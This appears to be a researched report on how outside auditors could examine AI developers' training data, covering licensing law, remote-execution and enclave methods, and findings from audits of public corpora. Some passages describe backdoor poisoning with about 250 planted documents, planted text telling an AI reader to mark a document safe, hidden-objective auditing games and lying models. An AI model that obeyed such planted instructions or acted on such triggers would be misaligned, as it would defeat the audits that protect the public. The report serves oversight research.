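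Publishers long argued that licences made new copyright exceptions unnecessary. Members of STM, the scientific publishers' trade association, promised in its *Text and Data Mining Declaration* (2017) to make licensing easy for non-commercial researchers. Since 2014, British copyright law has let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis for non-commercial research, and contracts cannot override this right. Hartgerink considered continuing his work through England for this reason.

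The European Union followed with its copyright directive of 2019. Article 3 lets research organisations and institutions such as libraries and museums mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They may also keep the copies securely to verify their results. Article 7(1) makes contract terms that conflict with this right unenforceable. Tilburg could now rely on Article 3 in a dispute like Hartgerink's, but Elsevier could respond that the article also lets publishers protect the security and integrity of their systems. The two sides would then have to argue over whether requiring researchers to use an API went further than necessary.

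Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, and allows mining for any purpose. But copyright holders can opt out, and the directive does not stop contracts from overriding the right to mine. A commercial auditor would normally have to rely on this weaker right.

University rules can be stricter than the law. DTU Library's *Text and data mining (TDM)* tells researchers at a Danish university to delete mined data when a project ends, although Article 3 allows them to keep copies for later verification. Publishers can also weaken the right to mine by choosing another country's law to govern the licence. Wolters Kluwer's *Unfair licensing practices* (2025), which summarises a report by the copyright reform group COMMUNIA, warns that a library that agrees to foreign law may be unable to use the European exception at all.

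Contracts have more power in the United States. A licence may promise in general terms to respect fair use but also forbid sharing the results of mining. In *Text & Data Mining*, Samberg and Zimmerman warn librarians that the specific prohibition normally overrides the general promise, so a badly drafted permission can leave researchers worse off than a licence that doesn't mention mining.

American law also forbids breaking the digital locks on e-books and films, even for a lawful use. In 2021 the Copyright Office recommended an exemption for text and data mining after finding that it was likely to be fair use, and the government renewed the exemption in 2024. It covers researchers at nonprofit universities, who must keep the copies secure and may look at the works only to verify their findings. The university must own its copies or hold a licence with no time limit, which rules out many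 subscriptions. The exemption does not override a contract that forbids mining.

Like fair use, all these laws help only people who already have lawful access to a work.

### AI clauses since 2023

After ChatGPT appeared, publishers began to worry that their articles would end up in commercial AI systems. From 2023 they added clauses restricting the use of AI to their contracts with libraries. In April SPARC (2024), a group that promotes open access, described attempts to impose such restrictions as widespread across the United States and Canada. *Licensing research content via agreements that authorize uses of artificial intelligence* (Samberg, Vollmer and Teremi, 2024) reported that some contracts banned AI tools whatever the scholarly purpose. Others required extra payment for training AI tools as part of text mining, according to the UC Office of Scholarly Communication (2024).

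These bans affect much more than chatbots. Samberg and Zimmerman give the example of a scholar studying happiness in novels. Counting words such as "joy" and "mirth" needs only a simple search, but finding characters who behave happily requires software trained to recognise the signs. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026) describes a materials science project at MIT that used about 12,000 papers on metal oxides. The researchers trained a neural network on human-labelled examples, then used it to extract the conditions for making each material. An auditor looking for dangerous instructions would need similar software, because authors can describe the same method in very different words.

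Elsevier's position was less strict than some of the contracts. While the University of North Carolina was resisting a near-total ban from Elsevier and Springer, Elsevier said in a statement to Rosenberger for *UNC Libraries still negotiating with publishers over AI contract language* that it accepted generative AI in a self-hosted or closed environment, as long as the articles did not train someone else's model. The library objected mainly because it had no way to know whether a student had pasted an article into ChatGPT, and it did not want to promise something it could not enforce.

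By 2025 the contracts in COMMUNIA's report had become more restrictive. One clause prohibited web browsers with built-in AI features. Another let the publisher decide "at its sole discretion" that a library had broken the rules, and then end the contract without a refund. Library managers said publishers had also become more willing to ban text mining altogether. Finland's library consortium and the American Chemical Society did not reach a 2025 agreement because they disagreed about liability.

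Libraries have responded mainly by negotiating together. An international coalition of library consortia published principles for AI clauses in 2024, and Oregon State University reported success in resisting restrictions. *AI Is Reigniting Decades-Old Questions Over Digital Rights*, in Tech Policy Press, describes how the library at the University of California, Berkeley shares contract language meant to protect publishers' security and sales without blocking research. In Europe, COMMUNIA wants the law to require publishers to license digital works to libraries on fair terms, and to stop contracts from using foreign law to avoid the research exception. The Association of Research Libraries took the American case to Congress in a briefing on fair use and AI, as Klosek and McColgan (2026) reported in *Public Policy Briefing* that February. In July, Schneider and colleagues restated the libraries'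 complaint that contract terms can "effectively eliminate" rights that copyright law provides.

Schneider and colleagues note that several academic publishers have sold content to AI companies. Some training corpora therefore probably contain licensed journal articles, which the developer may have promised the publisher not to show to outsiders. A developer bound by such a promise would need the publisher's consent to let an auditor read the articles, even if the developer welcomed the audit.

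### Who controls the analysis

Elsevier, Springer Nature and ProQuest all control which questions researchers can study, how fast they can work and what outputs they can use. They influence the questions mostly through the tools and material they provide, so a researcher who needs images or a trained classifier may have to abandon a project that nobody has formally refused. Limits on speed determine whether someone can check a whole literature or only a sample, and limits on quotation determine how much evidence a critic can publish. Hartgerink left out 550 journals after two refusals, but an auditor refused access to one company's training corpus would have no other custodian to ask.

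## The view that the same arrangement would work for AI auditors

Some researchers think the library arrangement would meet developers' main concerns about letting outsiders examine training data: trade secrets, personal information and the security of their systems. The main advocate is OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes free software for analysing private data. In 2024 it tested its software on a private collection of training text held by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group known for its open language models.

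### The case for controlled access

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, published in 2023, compares three ways for outsiders to examine a company's AI system. The company can hand over its data and models, but OpenMined rules this out for most commercial systems because confidentiality agreements are almost impossible to enforce once someone has a copy. The company can instead bring auditors to a secure site, as the US government does at its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. Approved researchers enter without their electronics, analyse confidential records and leave without their results, which an employee reviews and sends on later. The third option is an API, which is cheaper to run, but auditors can only ask the questions its designers expected, a limitation HathiTrust's web tools shared.

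OpenMined wanted auditors to have the freedom of a site visit without having to travel. Under its proposal, the AI company gives the auditor mock data with the same structure as the real data but invented contents. The auditor writes a program, tests it on the mock data and submits it. If the company approves the program, its own computers run it on the real data and return the result. This method is called remote execution, and OpenMined's software for it is PySyft. The auditor can request any computation but learns only what the company has agreed to release.

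Bucknall and Trager (2023) reached a similar position in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They take the term "structured access" from Toby Shevlane, who used it for controlled interaction with an AI system that prevents people from misusing the system or copying it to escape the controls. They interviewed 12 AI researchers to find the least access that different kinds of safety research need. One of them studied how models behave in situations they were not trained for. Without the training data, this researcher could not tell whether a worrying behaviour came directly from the data or the model had generalised to it.

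Bucknall and Trager describe levels of access to training data, from an unrestricted copy to a few general facts. Between these, a researcher might make a limited number of queries to check whether a given text is in the dataset. They suggest reserving sensitive access for trusted researchers and letting a board independent of the company's own research decide which projects qualify. They warn that developers may face "considerable legal barriers" to providing information about training data.

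In 2023, Bucknall and Trager described technical methods like OpenMined's as still under development. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, argued that the technology had matured enough that AI companies "can no longer use privacy, security, and IP as conclusive excuses" for refusing outside researchers. Beers and Toner work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early support of PySyft. Most of the published evidence comes from OpenMined and its partners.

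### How the parts correspond

Most parts of HathiTrust's service have a counterpart in an AI audit:

| HathiTrust | AI audit | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The library holds the books | The developer holds the training corpus | The audit examines the developer itself |
| The scholar installs software before the capsule can reach the books | The auditor writes code on mock data | The mock data shows the format of the real data |
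| The capsule runs the analysis | The developer's server or a secure enclave runs it | The auditor normally sees none of the text |
| Staff review the exports | The developer approves the code and then the result | The developer can refuse a question in advance |
| The scholar leaves with word counts or a table | The auditor leaves with a summary | The summary may embarrass the developer |

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts whatever it processes, so even the machine's owner cannot look inside. An enclave gives its user more privacy than a HathiTrust capsule, which HathiTrust could inspect.

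Remote execution restricts reading more than the capsule does. A historian in a capsule could read sample sentences to check whether her program had scored them correctly, whereas an auditor using PySyft has to rely on the developer to do this check or to release some examples.

### The EleutherAI demonstration

OpenMined and EleutherAI published *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* on 31 October 2024. They wanted to know whether an outside evaluator could find dangerous biological knowledge in a training corpus without reading it. For safety, they used three fairly harmless stand-ins: *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium; the influenza virus; and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is harmless in most adults but can make children and elderly people ill.

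EleutherAI hosted a corpus of more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text from the Falcon-RefinedWeb dataset, and some came from OpenOrca, a collection of example questions and answers. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, supplied another set that was not public and contained a lot of sensitive material about the three organisms.

The evaluator studied the mock data, wrote and tested a search program, and submitted the code. EleutherAI reviewed the code and ran it on the private corpus. The project's example code, OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024), uses two unconnected servers. Researchers can log in to the "low side", which holds only fake data. The "high side" holds the real data inside the developer's network. A member of the developer's staff carries approved code to the high side and approved results back.

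The program ranked documents by TF-IDF ("term frequency–inverse document frequency"), a standard method of keyword search. TF-IDF multiplies how often a word appears in a document by how rare the word is across the collection. Rarity is usually the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. A word found in all 200,000 documents has a rarity of log 1, or zero, while a word found in only 20 has a rarity of log 10,000, or about 9.2. In a search for a single word, rarity is the same for every document, so the ranking mostly reflects how heavily each document uses the word and takes no account of what the document says about it.

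OpenMined and EleutherAI measured each search against the documents they already knew to be dangerous. Precision is the share of flagged documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search flagged.

| Search term | Precision | Recall | Share of the corpus flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.03% |
| "RSV" | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.03% |

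The search for "subtilis" worked well, probably because people rarely write the name any other way. The search for "RSV" was much worse. It returned about 60 documents, of which only six or seven were relevant, and missed about four other relevant ones. "RSV" is also short for the Revised Standard Version of the Bible, which may explain some of the irrelevant results in ordinary web text. "Influenza" appears in a great deal of harmless health news, and many people write "flu" instead. OpenMined and EleutherAI looked at the documents that the searches had missed and found that many were about products and laboratory reagents.

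EleutherAI staff inspected roughly 60 flagged documents, and the evaluator received only a summary. OpenMined suggests that in such cases a developer might release a few samples so that the evaluator can interpret the results and improve the search.

OpenMined also argues that the search did not need to be perfect, because the question was only whether the corpus contained the organisms. That is a good defence of a positive answer, since one confirmed document is enough to establish it. A negative answer is less secure. If each relevant document has a 57% chance of being found, as with "influenza", the search would miss a single document 43% of the time, but would miss all of five documents only about 1.5% of the time. The second figure assumes that the misses are independent, and they often won't be. For example, the search would miss all five papers if they used only the name of a strain.

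In the demonstration, an outsider asked a new question about a private corpus and got a useful answer without seeing the text. The same procedure would work for any other analysis written in Python, including searches by meaning.

It was also an easy case. EleutherAI volunteered, and it had few commercial secrets to protect because much of the corpus came from datasets that anyone can download. A leading developer's corpus might hold ten trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per document, that would be ten billion documents, 50,000 times as many as in EleutherAI's corpus. A search that flagged 0.03% of them would return three million, far too many for staff to inspect by hand. The team could calculate recall only because it already knew which documents were dangerous, and nobody would know that in a real audit. OpenMined concluded that evaluators should measure how well a search performs on their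 own data before sending it.

The evaluator also could not confirm that EleutherAI had run the code on the promised data, and both organisations left this problem to future work. OpenMined had acknowledged the problem in 2023, when it described five possible versions of its system. The simplest, which can handle training data, requires the auditor to trust the company about what it has loaded onto the server.

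### Audits of Dailymotion and LinkedIn

OpenMined had already used PySyft with companies that had more at stake. After a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, governments and technology companies formed the Christchurch Call to reduce extremist content online. One of its projects let outside researchers study the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and Dailymotion, a French video site. According to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a profile on the UK government's website, four researchers queried logs of user activity that they could not see.

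The researchers got substantive answers. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of videos on Dailymotion received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. Another study found that Dailymotion's system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Beers and Toner say that the arrangement spared Dailymotion and the researchers an extensive legal review. But they note that companies using PySyft have so far been able to reject any question, and they want legislation as a backstop.

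The project also used differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that the output is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's records are in the data. Each query uses part of a "privacy budget" that the company sets in advance, and PySyft blocks further queries when the budget runs out. HathiTrust's reviewers had no comparable way to measure what a scholar might learn from many small exports.

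Differential privacy suits questions about millions of users better than a search for a few documents. If a developer added enough noise to hide whether any single document was present, a count of six or seven could easily be reported as zero or fifteen. An auditor looking for rare but dangerous material would need exact counts, and the developer would have to protect the data in other ways.

### Keeping the auditor's questions secret

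PySyft's basic procedure protects the developer's data but shows the developer all of the auditor's code. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, criticise OpenMined's 2023 proposal for this. They argue that the evaluator needs privacy too, and define a "mutual privacy problem" as a case where each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. They call training datasets "one of the more contentious points of conflict". Auditors need some access to them, but developers may have built them from users' content on other services, such as YouTube or Facebook, which competitors cannot get.

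Auditors have reasons to keep both their test questions and their methods secret. A developer that sees the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and questions about weapons or hacking may be dangerous to share. A developer that knows the method can prepare for it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which programmed some of its cars to recognise an official emissions test and behave differently during it. An AI developer would not need software to detect an audit, because it usually knows when one is taking place.

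The argument applies to searches of training data. To find out whether a model was trained on a secret set of test questions, an auditor has to compare the questions with the corpus, and under the basic procedure the developer would see the questions. A developer that saw a list of search terms could also remove the matching documents before running the program.

There is also a case for auditors sharing their methods with developers. After an early audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more problems if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but reply that developers could instead give auditors more information about the model, even if the auditors then spend time rediscovering what the developers already knew.

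### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Secure enclaves are one way to protect both sides. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks the fingerprint against the software it has agreed to, then sends its encrypted data to the enclave. The enclave runs the program, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The test used only public material, with GPT-2, an old model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. Preparing and approving the test took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, of which computation took only 71 seconds. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* said such methods still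 needed "significant efficiency improvements" before they could work for the most advanced models.

The first test with real secrets followed that August. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested one of Google DeepMind's Gemini Flash Lite models without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that AVERI, an independent research institute, used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects including biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and that Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

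The system also lets each side hide parts of its code, if the enclave can confirm that those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. In the Gemini test, Google could not rewrite its software to meet that condition, so some of its code went unchecked, and AVERI accepted this. An enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped verify the enclave, so the evaluators still had to place considerable trust in the company they were evaluating.

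A similar arrangement could work for training data. The developer would load its corpus into an enclave, the auditor would load a secret list of test questions, and the enclave would return the number of matches. Searching text takes much less computing power than running a large model, although the enclave would have to process tens of terabytes. The developer would want strict limits on the output, because a program it could not inspect might hide passages of the corpus in a long table of results but could fit very little into a single number.

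As of December 2026, there seems to be no public account of anyone using PySyft or a similar system to search a leading developer's real training corpus. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among its past partners but describes no such search. The Gemini pilot tested a finished model. Reuel and colleagues, who include OpenMined's Andrew Trask, list private access to datasets for third parties among the open problems in their field. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use PySyft in its AI evaluations, which may produce more evidence.

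Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reported that leading developers withheld training data for legal, reputational and competitive reasons. Controlled analysis can stop an auditor from copying the data, which addresses much of the competitive concern. The reputational risk remains, because an accurate summary of the data may be what the developer does not want to release.

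## The view that auditors must be able to read the training data

With remote execution, an auditor has to decide what to ask before seeing any of the text. Advocates of wider access see this as the method's main weakness, because large text collections tend to contain things that nobody thought to look for. Outsiders have been able to both read and run programs on several public training corpora. Their work gives a fair idea of which discoveries required reading the text and which could have come from an approved query.

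### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access that a developer can give an auditor:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs to the model and see its outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each word |
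| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model's internals, but not copy the weights |
| White-box | Examine, copy and retrain the model |
| Outside-the-box | Study how the developer built and used the model, including its code, documents, internal test results and training data |

An auditor with a complete copy of the weights may still know nothing about the training data, because only outside-the-box access includes that data. De facto white-box access applies the library practice of non-consumptive use to a model, letting the auditor analyse it freely without taking a copy.

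In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading private models mostly had black-box access, plus whatever summaries the developers chose to provide. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little. No one can test every possible input to a model, so an auditor who finds no problem may have tried the wrong ones, and one who does find a problem often can't tell where it came from. Training data can suggest what to test and help the auditor trace bad behaviour to its source. If a developer says further training has fixed a fault, an auditor can judge the fix better after seeing the examples used.

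Casper and colleagues think developers can give auditors access without handing over copies. They discuss methods such as OpenMined's use of mock data and a secure room at the developer's offices. They compare the room with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. They propose the room for auditors who need a model's weights, but auditors could also read training documents there without taking them away. Confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, like those in financial auditing, would add some protection.

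Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on black-box access, which they consider the minimum for a meaningful audit. Their best argument is that a model's output is direct evidence about the model, whereas a dangerous document in the corpus may have had no effect on it. Black-box tests also work on many different systems and still work after a developer changes its training methods. They think auditors often don't need full access to the training process, but they accept that outputs cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. This limitation is serious for an audit of training data, because if a developer says it removed dangerous biology from its corpus, the model's poor answers to biology questions are only weak evidence that it did.

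### Does more access always help?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested the value of access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model's internals they had access to.

The most useful resource depended on the task. In one experiment, the networks estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and larger networks generally reduced their error more than access to the model's internals did, because the answer is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. In another, the networks had to detect when a developer dishonestly reported the model's response to a different input. Networks that saw only the model's final predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries they made.

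A third experiment tested whether the networks could spot lies by language models. Goyal and colleagues measured the chance that a network would rank a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. On average, networks given 3,000 exchanges but no internals scored 0.90, while those given only 100 exchanges and one internal layer scored 0.92. With full access and the most data, the average was 0.99 for the kind of lie used in training but only 0.67 for other kinds. A classifier that an auditor trains on known dangerous documents could likewise do worse on unfamiliar kinds.

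None of these experiments gave the auditor any training data. Goyal and colleagues use "data" to mean queries to the model, and they leave access to the training corpus for future work. They cite an earlier "auditing game" in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data found it, and the team with only API access did not. This result supports giving auditors deeper access in general, but it doesn't show how much the training data contributed, because the successful team also had the weights.

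### What outsiders found in public corpora

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a filtered collection of 365 million web documents that Google had used to train its T5 model. They found that Google's patent site supplied more text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so much of their text was probably machine-translated. They also searched C4 for questions and answers from standard AI tests, and found that between under 2% and more than 50% appeared word for word, depending on the test. Approved queries could have produced all these numbers, though recognising the translations also required knowing something about how the patent site works.

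Dodge and colleagues' study of C4's filter depended more on reading. The filter had removed every document containing a word on a list of "bad" words, mostly sexual or offensive ones. They grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The filter had also removed 42% of documents that a language classifier labelled African American English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned English.

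A developer could run those comparisons for an auditor if it had kept the removed documents. But to check whether the filter was making mistakes, Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 removed documents that contained the words "lesbian" or "gay". They judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. An auditor checking a filter for dangerous biology would also have to read some of the documents it removed and some that it let through.

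In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran sixteen analyses of ten corpora using only software they built to count and search text. About half the documents in RedPajama, a public corpus, were duplicates. They also searched four corpora for 82 sets of test questions and found no sign of 67. A developer could run nearly all of these analyses on private data without showing anyone a document.

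Elazar and colleagues' counts of personal information show why an auditor should be careful about relying on numbers alone. Their software looked for text shaped like email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. They then checked 100 random matches of each type by hand. In C4, 99 of the 100 email addresses were real, but only 56 of the 100 IP addresses were. In the image descriptions of a LAION dataset, only 7 of the 100 supposed phone numbers were real. An auditor who received only the raw count would have believed that the dataset was full of phone numbers, a mistake that reading 100 short matches was enough to prevent.

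Counting can also reveal anomalies that it can't explain. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile, another public corpus, were exactly 8,194 characters long because they came from a set of mathematics exercises that someone had cut to a fixed length. A table of document lengths would show this spike, but an auditor would need to see a few of the documents, or at least their source labels, to know whether it mattered.

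Some material requires judgement even when an auditor can read it. Reuel and colleagues point out that a simple pattern search can find social security numbers, but deciding whether a passage infringes copyright requires knowledge of the law and of how the developer means to use the text. Identifying dangerous biology is more like the copyright case, because it also requires judgement.

### The search for abuse images in LAION-5B

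The best case for auditing without reading the data comes from images. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B, a public dataset of image links, for child sexual abuse material. Parts of the dataset had been used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel mainly matched the images' fingerprints, called hashes, against child protection organisations' lists. One of the tools, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can match pictures that are similar but not identical.

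The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers never viewed the abuse images, and that a Canadian child protection centre confirmed matches where it could. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images similar to known ones, which found more candidates for outside parties to verify. The auditor therefore didn't have to look at the images, although someone with legal authority still did.

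The project found more than 3,000 suspected images, and outsiders confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the project examined more than 32 million entries. That is under 1% of the dataset, so the true total could be higher. LAION (2024) later removed 2,236 links from the dataset, using lists of links and hashes from child protection organisations. This was more than twice the number that outsiders had confirmed for Thiel.

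An approved query could have found the known images, but Thiel searched for them because someone had read part of the dataset. Fortune (2023) reported that another researcher had noticed suspicious keywords in the descriptions of some images and tipped him off. In a private dataset, nobody outside the company would have seen those descriptions. The method also depends on lists that child protection organisations have built over years, and an auditor looking for dangerous biology has no comparable list.

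However, open access doesn't mean that anyone will look at the data. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes abuse images in NudeNet, a collection that researchers often download to build nudity detectors. Even with researchers using the collection for that purpose, it was the charity that found the images.

### Tracing a model's words to their source

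Newer tools trace a model's output back to its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of tokens of training text for the longest stretches that match a model's answer word for word, then retrieves and ranks the documents that contain them. A developer could run the matching privately and report only how much text matched, but then the auditor would not see the documents, which the tool is mainly meant to provide.

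Exact matching fails when someone changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming items such as variables in computer code and then searching for the original. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens but fell far behind another method on passages longer than 15. Each new name broke the passage into short fragments that also appear in many other documents. A lightly rewritten laboratory protocol would probably also escape a word-for-word search.

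Copying may also be the wrong thing to look for. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the OLMoTrace method to a language model's answers to moral questions and found little text that matched the training data. Of the words that matched, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its final decision. The training data presumably shaped the decisions, but a search for shared phrases could not show how.

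Training data attribution is meant to solve this by estimating which training examples most influenced an answer, whatever their wording. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, considered it feasible for the largest models, though nobody had tested the efficient versions at that scale. They estimated that preparing a model for such searches would take about as much computing as training it, and that a corpus of 60 billion text sequences would need about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of extra storage. They suggested that a developer could name the source of an influential document instead of showing its text. An auditor would then know which website had shaped a behaviour but might still have to guess what the model had learned from the page.

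### Finding 250 documents in a billion

The argument for reading the training data matters most if a few documents can change what a model does. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number needed stayed roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the larger models trained on much more ordinary text. Planting a more complicated behaviour might take more documents.

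Suppose that 250 documents in a corpus of one billion are relevant to an audit, and that an auditor reads documents at random. Each document has one chance in four million of being relevant. The chance that a sample of *n* documents misses all 250 is about e^(−*n*/4,000,000), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 12 million. Reading that many documents at a minute each would take 100 years of full-time work. The sample would contain three relevant documents on average, and the auditor would still have to recognise them among the rest.

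A classifier can check every document, but one that wrongly flags 1% of a billion documents raises 10 million false alarms. Even if it also catches all 250 relevant documents, only about one flagged document in 40,000 is relevant. Elazar and colleagues' method of checking 100 matches by hand works for common things such as phone numbers, but here the 100 matches would have about a 0.25% chance of including a relevant document. The auditor would learn that the classifier is unreliable, but not whether the corpus is safe.

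These figures are a problem for both sides, because neither a count of 10 million flagged documents nor permission to read them all is useful to an auditor. Reading helps mainly when software has already narrowed the search and the auditor needs to see why the software keeps making mistakes. For example, someone who read a few dozen false alarms might notice that most were pages from veterinary textbooks and write a rule to exclude them. An auditor who receives only totals has to guess at such rules. EleutherAI's test had the same difficulty on a small scale, since its search for "influenza" missed 43% of the relevant documents.

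Research on filtering gives another reason to care about what remains in a corpus. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about dangerous biology before training, then tried to teach the models that knowledge. The filtered models resisted this much better than models whose safeguards came from later training, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A developer could therefore reasonably present filtering as a safety measure, and an auditor would want to know how much the filter missed.

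The same knowledge can also appear in many forms. *Deep Ignorance* includes instructions for a language model to turn a dense scientific document into a lecture or a multiple-choice exam. A keyword search might find the lecture, which keeps the technical terms and numbers, but it might miss the exam, which tests the same knowledge in short questions and may leave out much of the telltale vocabulary.

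Some harmful training data looks harmless. Researchers showed in 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave. An auditor reading such data would not reliably catch it either. The auditor might have to train a small model on it and test how the model behaves, which a custodian could allow without releasing the text.

### Reading inside the locked environment

Supporters of the library arrangement can reply that it never banned reading. HathiTrust let scholars look at passages in a capsule to verify results and improve their programs. That rule would allow most of the reading in the studies of public corpora, including the 50 documents that Dodge and colleagues examined and the samples of 100 matches. A developer using PySyft could likewise show auditors a random sample of the documents their code flagged, on a screen in a secure room. A sample of unflagged documents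 would also help, because it might reveal a common kind of material that the search missed.

Under the capsule rule, an auditor could not browse in the hope of noticing something strange, as the researcher who tipped off Thiel seems to have done. A contract could let the auditor read a fixed number of randomly chosen documents for this purpose. Reading a few thousand would give the auditor a good sense of the corpus, but hardly any chance of finding 250 planted documents.

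A language model could do much more of the reading. The auditor would load it into a secure enclave with the corpus and ask, for each document, whether the text would help someone grow a pathogen or seems designed to influence an AI model. Unlike a keyword search, the model could recognise a reworded protocol. It could also return only a score and a category. The Gemini test in August 2026 ran a language model inside an enclave.

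Reading all the training data need not take a prohibitive amount of computing. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses about a third as much computing to read a token as to train on it. A model one-hundredth the size of the audited one could therefore read the entire corpus with about 0.3% of the computing used in training, and pass anything suspicious to a larger model. Enclaves would add overhead, and the developer would have to supply the machines or let the auditor bring its own.

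The model would also make mistakes. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would still produce 100,000 false alarms in a billion documents. Someone who planted a dangerous document might also include instructions telling any AI reader to mark it as safe. To measure how much the model misses, the auditor could secretly mix 200 known dangerous documents into the copy of the corpus in the enclave. If the model found 190 of them, its recall would be about 95% for documents of that kind, but the test would not cover dangers the auditor had never thought of.

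Someone would then have to read the documents that both models ranked as most suspicious, perhaps a few hundred. The developer's staff could do this, as EleutherAI's did, but they would be judging their own employer's data. If the auditor reads them instead, the developer has to show an outsider the documents it may most want to keep private.

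## The view that training data should stay closed

Developers have several reasons for keeping outsiders away from their training data, and some would apply even if auditors never copied a document. A table of counts can reveal a trade secret, and an accurate finding can help someone sue them. People who want the data closed usually propose a public summary of the data or tests of the finished model instead.

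### Trade secrets in the choice of data

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers claim trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and the methods it uses to clean them. They give the example of developers collecting legal text. Most would think of the courts' own websites, but one that also used Justia, a less obvious source, might end up with a better model. A rival that learned this could collect the same material. The secret is the decision to use Justia, since anyone can read the pages.

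The library model protects the text and releases facts about it, but facts about training data can also be commercially sensitive. HathiTrust's reviewers would have had little reason to withhold a table showing how many documents came from each website. If an AI developer released the same table to an auditor, a competitor could use it to work out which specialist sources the developer thought worth collecting. xAI argues that disclosing even the total amount of data would help rivals find gaps in their own datasets.

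So far xAI has not shown that it has such secrets. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had argued only in general terms. It had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap.

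Controlled analysis could address much of this concern, because most safety questions can be answered without disclosing the full mixture. An auditor who wants to know how many documents about enhancing viruses remained after filtering needs only one number, from which a rival would learn very little. If the auditor then asks where those documents came from, the developer could replace the source names with codes. The export reviewer would also have to track earlier counts, because together they could reveal the full mixture.

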